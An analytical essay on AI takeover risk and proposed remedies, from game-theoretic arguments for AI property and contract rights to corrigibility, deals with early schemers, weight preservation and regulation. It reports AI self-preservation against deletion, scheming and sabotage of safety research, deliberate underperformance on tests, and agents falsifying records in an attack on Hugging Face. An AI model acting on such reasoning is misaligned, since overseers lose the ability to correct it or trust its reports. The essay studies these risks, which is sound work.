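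The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants from June to October 2022. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined to include a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a disaster in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%.

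The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters' median date for an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030, but it happened in 2025. This is a reason to trust the low extinction figures less, though forecasters who misjudged AI's progress in mathematics could still be right about extinction.

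The superforecasters' figure for extinction supports Lovelock's "highly unlikely". The researchers' 5% is harder to classify. That 5% also covers permanent disempowerment, which Lovelock expected. The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change calls anything below 10% "very unlikely", but few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing.

The low figures are less useful to Lovelock because he thought that cyborgs would soon be in charge. A forecaster may think extinction by 2100 very unlikely only because they think a takeover by then is very unlikely. For example, the superforecasters' 0.38% is compatible with Greenblatt's 25% if the chance of a takeover is about 1.5% and extinction can't happen any other way. To call extermination highly unlikely, Lovelock would need a low estimate of the chance of extinction after a takeover, and those who have estimated this mostly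 give figures too high to support that claim.

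## Property and contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein think present law gives moderately powerful AI systems a reason to try to take control, and machines that succeeded might kill everyone. They think a different law could remove that reason, and they propose that governments give AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property, and to sue those who harm them. The proposal is meant to protect people, whether or not machines can suffer.

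### The game under present law

The company that made an AI system owns it and may retrain or delete it, with the backing of the police and courts. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this to any capable system that is even partly misaligned. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The company benefits from replacing the system, but the danger that the system will fight back falls on everyone who might come to the company's aid, which could be all of humanity.

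A machine that expects its owner to delete it has a reason to strike first, and to strike hard. If it killed only the chief executive who ordered the shutdown, other people would come after it. People likewise have little reason to disable a dangerous machine only for a while. An attack in this game is therefore an attempt to defeat the other side permanently. Each side's payoff measures how well it achieves its goals, and the AIs' payoff comes first:

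| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

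The numbers are invented, and at this stage only their order matters. The order reflects the assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources the other side would have used, that attacking is better than being caught defending, and that fighting destroys things. Because of that destruction, the two payoffs add up to 6,000 in peace, 5,000 after a one-sided attack and 2,000 after a mutual one.

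Threatening the machines with punishment wouldn't change their choice, because a machine that already expects to be deleted has nothing left to lose. Economists similarly argue that someone already facing the death penalty can't be deterred from another crime by a heavier sentence.

### A right not to be deleted

One reform would be to forbid owners to delete a capable AI or change its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them around the clock. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AIs and leaving them alone, and the AIs choose between attacking and obeying. When humans exploit AIs that obey, the reform raises the AIs' payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The other payoffs stay the same.

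Humans still do best by exploiting obedient AIs (a payoff of 3,500 versus 3,000), but exploited AIs now do better by obeying than by attacking (1,500 versus 1,000). Neither side starts a war, and both are better off than if they had fought.

This peace would last only while people treated the AIs badly. If people left them alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking but only 3,000 by obeying.

It would also be fragile, because the right has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AIs, or they will rebel, and it has to take less than 2,000 from humans, or humans will do better by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game under present law would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no version of the right would make obedience and exploitation the best replies to each other. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000, which would leave them with less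 than 2,999, so they would rather leave obedient AIs alone and get 3,000. The AIs would then rather attack and get 3,999.

The collapse is less sudden than it sounds. When no pair of choices is stable, game theorists look for a solution in which each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the right gives obedient AIs 1,001, the AIs attack only about one time in 500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,500, they attack about one time in three. What the right gives AIs comes out of what humans gain by exploiting them, so humans have less to give when that gain is smaller.

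Salib and Goldstein's stronger objection is that machines would not trust people to honor the right. Everything it gives machines comes from people, so people would be tempted to abolish it when it became burdensome, or to attack before the machines grew stronger. People have not been generous in granting rights that burden them. Most people accept that animals can suffer, but factory farming is legal and common, and consumers will pay little to prevent the suffering. If the machines expected people to break the promise, both sides would be back in the original game.

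### Many small bargains

A contract is different because both sides gain from it. Suppose a buyer and a seller each get 1 if they do not trade and 3 if they do. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing, and a seller who takes the money and keeps the goods does equally well. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so rational people would not trade. With a court that makes cheaters pay, cheating an honest partner brings only 2, less than the 3 from an honest trade.

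Salib and Goldstein have ordinary bargains between humans and AIs in mind. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own projects. Under present law, the other party could refuse to provide the computing power, and the AI's owner could confiscate whatever the AI earned. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to attack each other would not work, because no court would be left to enforce it if an AI broke the promise and destroyed humanity.

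In the model with contract rights, each side gets 3 from every exchange until somebody attacks, which ends the game. A successful attack yields 5,000, but after 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001. An appendix gives an example with smaller numbers, in which an exchange is worth 4 to each side and a one-sided attack is worth 10. Three exchanges, worth 12, are then better than an attack.

Studies of human conflict provide some evidence that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies that linked trade with peace as studies that found the opposite. But everyone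 in these studies was human, and neither side could have replaced the other's workers by copying its own.

### How patient the machines must be

The figure of 1,667 exchanges depends on 5,000 being the attacker's total for the whole game in the model. An AI that trades 1,000 times and then attacks therefore loses the 3,000 it has already earned. A real machine would probably keep much of what it had gained, as the prime-finder would keep its primes.

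If an attacker keeps its earlier gains, the three-round example no longer ends in peace. An AI that has earned 8 from two exchanges can raise its total to 18 by attacking in the third round, but only to 12 by trading. Humans can do the same, so both sides plan to attack in the third round. Each then does better by attacking in the second round, before the other does, and by the same reasoning in the first. The two sides can avoid this only if there is no exchange that both know will be the last. Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation requires a game without a fixed end, and they think trade between humans and machines could continue indefinitely.

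They leave out impatience, and say in a note that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. This is true only if the machines are very patient. If each exchange counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, an endless series of exchanges worth 3 each before discounting adds up to only 30, far less than 5,000.

A fairer test would compare what the machines could gain by attacking now with what they expect from future trade, and would include the 3,000 that they have in peacetime anyway. Here is an illustration, using the payoffs from the original game. By attacking, the machines get 5,000 instead of 3,000, an extra 2,000. Suppose that from next year, trade would add an amount *g* each year, beyond what the machines could make alone, and that they value each year at 0.9 of the year before. Future trade is then worth

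*g*(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 9*g*

to them now. Peace is better if 9*g* is more than 2,000, which means that trade must add more than about 222 a year. At 3 per exchange, 75 exchanges a year would be enough. This doesn't seem a lot for a machine that works day and night.

The threshold depends heavily on the machine's patience. Trade has to add only about 20 a year if the machine values each year 99% as much as the year before, but 2,000 a year if it values each year half as much as the last. A machine that cares only about this week would give future trade almost no weight, though it might also have little use for the world's resources.

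The condition "beyond what the machines could make alone" is harder to meet than it looks. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attack ends all exchange. This is true if the machines kill everyone, but machines that took control could instead force people to work. In the earlier example of a person who does repairs for a machine, forced labour brought the machine twice as much as trade did, before subtracting the cost of using force. If that cost were smaller than the extra gain, even very valuable human work would give machines no reason to prefer contracts.

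### Property, damages and the rights left out

A right to make contracts would be useless to an AI that could not keep what it earned, so it also needs a right to own property. It needs a right to sue for damage, because otherwise a person could offer not to destroy it as their side of a "bargain". Courts would have to give it a fair hearing in these cases.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate the danger with the Portuguese Inquisition. Inquisitors went after wealthy merchants of Jewish descent because they could take all of a victim's assets and use them to fund the search for more victims. Lenders could not recover money they had lent to an imprisoned merchant, so foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant.

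Some proponents of property and contract rights for AI systems do not want machines to have every right that humans have. A right to improve themselves could suddenly make machines much more powerful, and people who expected this would have less reason to respect the machines' other rights. A right to privacy would let machines hide new abilities, making it harder for each side to judge who would win a war. A right to reproduce would be dangerous because an AI can copy itself far more quickly than people can raise children.

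Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether machines should vote. Machines without a vote might fear that a future government would tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants cannot vote in most elections either, but few governments take all their property, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them.

This reply is reasonable for countries with independent courts. But the Portuguese example counts against it. Portugal ruined its own commercial class even though it profited from that class's trade, and the king and nobles could do little to stop the church. Popular anger at rich machines might have a similar effect. A machine that knew this history might want more protection than an assurance that confiscation would be bad for business.

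### Peace still depends on trust

Contract rights make it best for each side to keep the peace if the other does, but each side still does best to attack if the other attacks. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

How much suspicion the peace can survive depends on how valuable trade is. Suppose that each side expects a total of *C* from lasting trade, and believes there is a chance *q* that the other will attack. With the payoffs in the model, trading is better than attacking if

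*q* < (*C* − 5,000) / (*C* − 4,000)

If *C* is 5,001, the total after 1,667 exchanges, a suspicion of 0.1% is enough to make attacking the better choice. If *C* is 6,000, which takes 2,000 exchanges, keeping the peace is better as long as the suspicion is below 50%. If *C* is 10,000, the threshold is about 83%. Salib and Goldstein are optimistic because they expect the gains from trade to be enormous. They accept that the two sides would need some other way to coordinate if the gains were smaller or if either side doubted that the other was rational.

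Salib and Goldstein think the law could help prevent conflict even if it did not change the payoffs, because giving machines rights would show that people understood the benefits of trade and intended to keep the peace. Some political scientists would reply that agreements between rivals last only while they suit both sides, whatever the law says. If so, the gains from trade might produce AI rights without anyone planning them. Salib and Goldstein answer that judges will not set aside written law on the basis of game theory, and that companies will not give obsolete systems their own bank accounts unless forced to.

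A firm that has spent billions of dollars training an AI system probably has little reason to welcome a law that lets the system keep its wages. The firm could offer the system private deals without any new law, but the system would have to trust the firm to honor them.

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit and certainly before any system reaches moderate power. People could still force weaker machines to work for nothing, so choosing to pay them would be better evidence of good intentions than a promise. One reason not to start too soon is that AI systems sometimes agree to foolish contracts. Most American states let children cancel their contracts because children may do the same. One customer talked a company's chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

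People might find the rights hard to withdraw once machines were part of everyday business. Salib and Goldstein reply that people would unite against AI systems that had tried to take over, whatever rights those systems had. This is plausible after an obvious attack. But it also gives machines reason to think people would suspend the rights in an emergency, so any machine that expected people to panic would have a reason to prepare.

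### If the game is a different one

Humans and machines may not start in a prisoner's dilemma. If a one-sided attack were worth only 2,500 to the attacker, because it destroyed more, they would already be in an assurance game, and each would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other not to attack. If each side lost 1,000 from a mutual attack instead of gaining 1,000, the game would be chicken, in which each side wants to attack only if the other will not.

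Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma because it describes many conflicts outside the law and is the hardest of these games to escape. A remedy that works there should also work in easier cases. It works in the game of chicken if trade is worth more than 5,000, because keeping the peace is then the best response whether the other side keeps the peace or attacks.

The claim that property and contract rights for AI systems are worth the risk relies on war being almost certain without them. That is true in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, so the claim is harder to defend in those games. In an assurance game, people might be able to keep the peace by building trust, without letting machines acquire money and property that could make them more dangerous.

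### When there would be nobody left to sue

Courts can punish an AI for cheating a customer, but not for an attack that wipes out humans, including the judges and police. Salib and Goldstein accept this. In their model, courts protect small bargains, while the prospect of losing all future bargains keeps AIs from attacking.

Rights would also make punishments short of deletion possible. A machine with money and customers has something to lose, so a court could fine it or bar it from a line of business, as it might bar a dishonest lawyer from practising. The court could then match the penalty to the offence.

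High-power AI would have no reason to care about property and contract rights. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if the first systems that people consider for rights are already this powerful.

Salib and Goldstein argue that greater power need not make machines more hostile. A very capable AI that was short of energy might build working fusion reactors instead of taking power from people. It might then be short of chips, and human work would be useful to it again because of comparative advantage. They also mention the small fish that safely enter predators' mouths to clean their teeth, an arrangement that no court has to enforce. But the predator will go on needing clean teeth, while a machine that could build fusion reactors could presumably also build chip factories, and then it might no longer need people's help.

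### Paying for a takeover

Property could help a machine take over later. The machine might trade honestly for years, spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence, and attack once it was strong enough.

Salib and Goldstein reply that this is a danger only with a particular kind of machine. It would have to start with moderate power, become much stronger by using its rights, and end up so strong that it neither feared a war nor gained from trade. They argue that granting rights to a truly weak machine would make little difference. A machine that needed only money to become a threat was never weak, since it could also get money by winning people's help or copying itself across the internet. In their model, moderately powerful machines attack at once if they have no rights, so giving them rights would at worst delay the war.

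But a delay could do people great harm. Salib and Goldstein concede that people might have won the early war and learned not to build such machines again, but would have no hope of winning the later one. Suppose that people would have a 50% chance of winning an early war and would certainly lose a later one. Leaving aside the damage from the early war, rights make a human defeat less likely only if the peace has a more than 50% chance of lasting. If people would have a 90% chance of winning an early war, the peace would need a more than 90% chance of lasting.

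Salib and Goldstein would pair AI systems' rights with duties meant to keep the systems from becoming strong enough to attack. The law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to increase their own abilities without human oversight. It could also stop them from getting better at jobs that people still do best, so that they would still need people. AI systems might have to record what they use their computing power for and give regulators copies of themselves to examine. Penalties would depend on how much closer an offence had brought a system to being uncontrollable, because a system that secretly made itself stronger might not have harmed anyone yet.

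These duties might restrain a machine that was still far from being able to ignore all fines. But a fine would do little to deter a machine that was one step away, so regulators would have to catch it early. They could not rely on the machine's own records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July looked for ways to falsify their records, though they were far weaker than the machines in this argument.

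People could also make an attack riskier for machines by having a system for shutting down dangerous AI everywhere, even if it had only a fair chance of working. The "dead hand" system that Salib and Goldstein suggest could cripple the production of the most advanced AI chips if machines attacked. This could harm the machines greatly but people only modestly, since most ordinary computing uses other chips. Such a system would be less useful against machines that had already stockpiled chips or learned to make them elsewhere.

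### One machine or a million copies

A court may find it harder to decide whom to fine when an AI breaks a contract than when a person does, because the AI might run as a million copies, start new ones during the trial and delete the one that signed. If each copy counted as a separate owner, a group of copies could leave all the property with some of its members and give all the risky work to others that owned nothing a court could take.

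Salib and Goldstein consider how to count AI systems an important question but do not try to settle it. They suggest that copies with identical goals that could coordinate would be a single decision-maker. They also think that the first AI of roughly human ability might discourage investment in others, leaving only one machine that mattered. In that case, a court could fine all the copies for what one of them did, which would matter to all of them because it would take resources from their common goal.

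This works less well if the copies learn different things and develop different goals, or if rival companies build several capable systems, as they are doing now. A fine on one machine might then please its competitors. A single machine could also start a war that the others would have preferred to avoid, which the model can't represent because it treats all the AIs as one player. Denying machines the right to copy themselves without oversight would make the copies easier to count, but only if people could find unauthorized ones.

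## Other rules and incentives

Salib and Goldstein want to give machines a reason for peace, whatever their goals. Others would rather change those goals, limit what machines can do, pay them for particular kinds of help, or change what is profitable for the companies that build them.

### Goals that include people

Alignment is the attempt to build machines with the goals their makers intend. Developers mostly attempt it through training, using rewards and written principles.

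If alignment succeeded, nobody would need to restrain a machine's self-interest. Suppose the system that wants to cure malaria also wants people to live and to run their own affairs. Killing them would then be about the worst thing it could do for its goals. Even its instrumental goals would help people, because it would want to stay switched on partly to protect them.

Changing a machine's goals is also the only remedy that could work once the machine is powerful enough to do without trade and ignore punishment. But every developer able to build such a machine would have to succeed, and a failure would be hard to detect because a misaligned machine that expected its makers to retrain it would have good reason to act like an aligned one. Researchers are trying to detect AI systems' goals by studying their internal workings, but they can't yet do this reliably.

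A machine whose goals are almost right could also be dangerous, because it has reason to protect those goals, as Claude models did in experiments by Lynch and colleagues. Many researchers therefore also want machines that let people correct them.

### Machines that accept correction

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) why a machine might want to let people switch it off. Their machine is designed to do what people want but is unsure what that is. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. But if it shows people the plan and lets them switch it off, they will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so showing them the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

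This depends on people judging well. If they judge the plan correctly with probability *r*, asking is worth 10*r* − 4, which is more than 2 only if *r* is above 60%. A machine that was already sure what people wanted would gain nothing by asking. The argument is therefore weakest for the most capable machines, and it doesn't apply to a machine that doesn't care what people want.

A developer could instead try to make shutdown worth exactly as much to the machine as continuing to run. Nate Soares and colleagues examined this idea in "Corrigibility" (2015). One problem is that such a machine has no reason to keep its off switch working.

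Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in "Law-Following AI" (2025) that developers build AI agents to refuse to break the law, even on their owners' orders. If training instilled this, it would restrain even a machine that no court could punish. Laws against murder, theft and hacking already exist, so developers wouldn't first have to agree on everything that people value. Breaches would also be easier to recognise than bad values, because victims and police already look for crimes. But laws can change, and a machine with other goals might lobby for laws that suited those goals. The gradual loss of control that Kulveit and coauthors describe might also happen without anyone breaking the law.

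Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* has the more modest aim of making machines cautious, so that a misaligned one would prefer a small, certain payment to a risky takeover. For example, suppose that a share *x* of the world's resources is worth *x*/(*x* + 0.01) to a machine. Owning 1% is then worth about half as much to it as owning everything. If a takeover had a 50% chance of success, an offer of about 1% would be enough to prevent it, while a machine that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want 50%. If the chance were 99%, however, even the cautious machine would want nearly half of everything. Caution therefore helps mostly when machines are only moderately powerful. Developers could test for it by offering a machine gambles, but a machine that is cautious with small stakes may not be cautious when the whole world is at stake.

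### Measuring machines and slowing them down

Goldstein suggests a remedy for each cause of war he describes. To stop the two sides from disagreeing about who would win, he recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include AI. He also wants developers to build systems that analyse evidence much as people do.

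His own account of the problem suggests the objection that nobody can convert a test score into a chance of victory. A war game at least has a winner, but its designers have to guess how well weapons that nobody has used would work. A machine can also do badly in a test on purpose, and testers would discover this only if they found a way to bring out the hidden ability or the machine used it.

Accurate measurement would not remove the commitment problem either. In the two-round example, both sides knew the odds exactly, and that knowledge led humans to attack. Better tests might even make such an attack more likely by showing people how fast their odds were worsening.

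Goldstein therefore also wants to limit how fast AI systems improve and to stop them from improving one another. In the two-round example, peace is possible if people expect their chance of victory to stay at 35% or higher, so a limit that kept it there would remove the reason to attack. But a moderately powerful machine might consider the limit itself worth fighting over, so governments would do better to impose it while machines are too weak to resist.

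For a limit on computing power to work, every company and country with enough chips would have to comply. Inspectors could find large data centres by their electricity use, but they couldn't see from outside that a company had found a more efficient way to train its models. Some abilities also appear suddenly, so limiting computing power doesn't reliably limit what machines can do.

### A country for machines, or a vote

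Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica. If war broke out, the fighting might then stay near a border that both sides recognised. He also borrows an idea that the physicist Leo Szilard published in 1955. People could publish a "price list" that named, for each human city, the cluster of computers they would destroy if machines destroyed that city.

These ideas work only if machines can lose something comparable to what people can lose. A machine with copies in a dozen countries would lose little if it lost one cluster. A territory would also give machines power stations and factories that people could no longer inspect, and such a sudden shift in power can cause a war. If the territory were in Antarctica, the seven countries that claim parts of the continent would have to agree. Guards could see ships and robots crossing the border, but software could cross it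 without anyone noticing.

Goldstein's case for political participation rests on the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. People could give AI systems citizenship in existing democracies or help them set up their own democratic state. He also suggests giving them a strong national identity, so that they side with their country instead of with other machines. This might make a human–machine war less likely, but patriotic machines could make wars between countries worse.

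The evidence for the democratic peace comes entirely from human states. The political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have argued that countries are especially prone to war while they are becoming democracies, and a new AI state would be in that position. If each copy of a machine could vote in elections, machines could outnumber human voters within days and take control legally. If all the copies shared one vote, they would have little reason to trust elections to protect them. Election officials would also need a way to tell a new citizen from a copy of an existing one.

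### Paying a machine to confess

Companies could also make deals with machines they suspect of being misaligned. Julian Stastny and coauthors work out such a deal in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025). They use "schemer" to mean, roughly, an AI that hides its misalignment and undermines its makers when it can. They focus on early schemers, which have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

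An AI can't legally sign a contract, so the company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a favourite cause or computing time to think about its own values. Most of it would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned and stop sabotaging safety research. It would also reveal security flaws and any secret signals its copies used to cooperate, and agree not to try to take over. A confession could be the most valuable part, because it might persuade the company not to release a more dangerous successor.

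An early schemer might accept a deal because its alternatives are poor. Its company will soon replace it, and a successor that took over might have quite different goals and see no reason to reward it. The schemer can negotiate with people because, unlike the successor, they already exist.

Suppose a later AI has a 60% chance of taking over, and an early AI's help would cut this to 40%. People offer the early AI 1% of the world's resources if they stay in control. The early AI values resources in proportion to their amount, has a 0.1% chance of taking over by itself, and thinks there is only a 25% chance that people will keep their promise. The deal gives it an expected 0.6 × 0.25 × 1%, or 0.15%, of the world's resources, which is more than the 0.1% it could expect from trying to take over. The deal also raises people's expected share from 40% to at least 59.4%.

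People would have to offer a stronger AI much more. If it had a 1% chance of taking over by itself, they would have to offer it about 6.7% of everything. At 10%, they would have to offer two-thirds, and at 20%, no offer would be large enough.

Lukas Finnveden reaches a similar conclusion in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025). He imagines people sincerely offering an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will follow through, and the AI halves the offer's value because it can't trust the evidence it sees, the offer is worth 12.5% of all future resources to the AI. That might prevent a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but Finnveden is hesitant about giving away so much.

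He is more hopeful about machines that have different goals from one another, because they would also find it hard to trust each other's promises. Machines that want very little need less persuading. Finnveden thinks an AI content with a millionth of the universe could probably expect to get it without any promise, because at least one person in a thousand would be grateful enough for its help to give it a thousandth of what they had.

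Finnveden estimates, very roughly, that if an AI company promised a tenth of its shares for payments to AIs, this might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points on his own view of the risk. This would be well worth having if the risk is anywhere near what he believes, but nearly all of the risk would remain.

Paying for confessions could also produce false ones. Stastny and coauthors expect that some AIs with nothing to reveal will offer deals anyway, and would pay only those that really were scheming and could help. A reader of Finnveden's notes worries that a dangerous AI could use a trade to improve its chances of taking over, for instance by claiming to want only some harmless scientific simulations.

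Deals have the advantage of not requiring a new law. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) discusses deals that a few developers, researchers or independent funders could start, and considers such deals more valuable when there is little political will to do anything else.

### Why a machine might doubt the promise

Developers control almost everything an AI sees and remembers. They can hear what it reveals in a negotiation, wipe its memory, and start again knowing its secrets. They also regularly lie to AI systems to test them. An AI offered money for evidence of its own misalignment might reasonably suspect that it was in an experiment and that the money did not exist. The blackmail tests and similar experiments taught researchers a great deal, but they also gave future models a reason to be suspicious.

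Finnveden suggests three ways to make promises more believable in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025):

- Companies could refuse to lie about deals or to test models with fake ones.
- They could choose a particular string of text and promise never to lie when it is present. They would filter the string out of messages from users, so that nobody else could misuse it.
- They could promise to compensate an AI that helped people and suffered for it, especially if they had deceived it.

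Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops the idea into a policy that a company could adopt.

The company's staff would have to follow these rules for years, and the AI could hardly check whether they did. Outside inspectors could check for it, but the AI would have to believe that the inspectors were real. One of Finnveden's readers also doubts that any company can guarantee an AI a share of the distant future, since the company may not have the power to deliver it. Small, immediate payments are easier to prove, but Finnveden points out that machines that care mainly about the near future are also less likely to want to take over.

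Some of the AI's promises are easier to check than others. People can test a security flaw the day the AI reveals it, but they may need years to find out whether it has stopped sabotaging their research.

### Keeping old models

Anthropic has already made machines one promise that costs it little. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company says that for at least as long as it exists, it will keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and with them a company can run a retired model again.

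One of its reasons is safety, since a model may have less motive to resist retirement if retirement isn't permanent. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their wishes about future models, but doesn't promise to act on those wishes. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was largely neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic provided both. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026.

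The promise could reassure a machine that only wanted to exist. It would do little for one that wanted to finish a task, like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, because, as one reader of Finnveden's notes points out, a machine in a vault can't get the coffee either.

Keeping the weights may also be dangerous. *On model weight preservation* imagines a model so harmful that Anthropic has to shut it down at once. Somebody might later steal its weights, or another AI might smuggle them out. If Anthropic would break its promise to keep weights in such a case, the promise is least reliable for the most dangerous machines, which it would be most useful to reassure.

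*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* extends the idea to anything harmless that an AI wants and people can easily provide. It still recommends avoiding unwanted motives in the first place, and ideally slowing AI development to ensure this.

### When others bear the risk

A company may build a dangerous machine even if its managers understand the danger. Suppose launching a new system would earn a company $5 billion but have a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, twice the profit. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and the launch looks like a good investment.

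Competition makes this worse. A company that waits until its system is safer may lose customers to a rival that launches at once. If the rival's system is just as dangerous, waiting does little to reduce the risk. The companies might all prefer that everyone wait, but each might still do better by launching. This is a prisoner's dilemma between humans and doesn't involve machines' self-interest.

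Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warns of such a "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), but he also thinks companies can compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in those practices.

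Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's competitors copy its speed as well as its caution and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

### Liability

Companies would have more reason to be careful if courts made them pay for the damage they caused. Amodei wants to keep the ordinary rule that a company is liable for harm if it didn't take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying AI regulations should not be a defence. Both think liability isn't enough by itself.

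A court can't collect a trillion dollars from the $100 billion company, for example. Also, under the ordinary rule, a company that took reasonable care would owe nothing, however great the damage, and nobody knows how much care is reasonable with a machine that might be able to defeat humanity.

As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, but under this rule a court could also make a company pay for the larger disaster it had risked. This would work while machines are weak enough that people survive their accidents. Victims would usually notice the harm, though they might need the company's records to prove who was at fault.

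### Inspectors inside the companies

Outside audits could reveal dangers before anyone is harmed. In September, Amodei proposed that each leading AI company admit independent evaluators, with the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this didn't commit his company to any particular policy.

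Evaluators would be most useful while people can still understand what machines are doing. A moderate-power machine might deceive both its makers and the evaluators. Companies can also obstruct evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could satisfy a legal duty to report risks with a document written only for that purpose. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework to comply with a Californian law and another that sets out its real policy.

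On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so no court could punish a breach even if an auditor discovered one.

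The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act (2024) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models itself, have a model withdrawn from the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But these duties apply to models on the European market, and are harder to enforce for a model that a company uses only internally, to build the next one.

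### A speed limit

The use of AI to build better AI is Amodei's main concern in the November essay. He asks Congress for five things, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises:

- Companies would have to assess the risks before they trained an advanced model or used it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
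- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it could help to develop its successors.
- Companies would have to meet safety standards before making their models more capable.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already makes its most advanced new models wait 14 days, except for safety work.

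A waiting period limits how often AI can improve itself. If each AI model had to wait 90 days before it could help build the next, there could be only about four such steps a year, however fast training became. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. But the rule wouldn't limit how much better each AI model was than the last, and in the bargaining model the danger comes from large, sudden shifts in power.

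Evaluators could check a company's records to see which models had done what. The exception for safety work would be harder to police, because research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful too.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October. Anthropic itself released two earlier in November, the month it first sold shares to the public, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). One company's delay therefore does little unless others delay too. But rivals who agree to slow down may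 break competition law, and Amodei says some kinds of cooperation would need the government's support.

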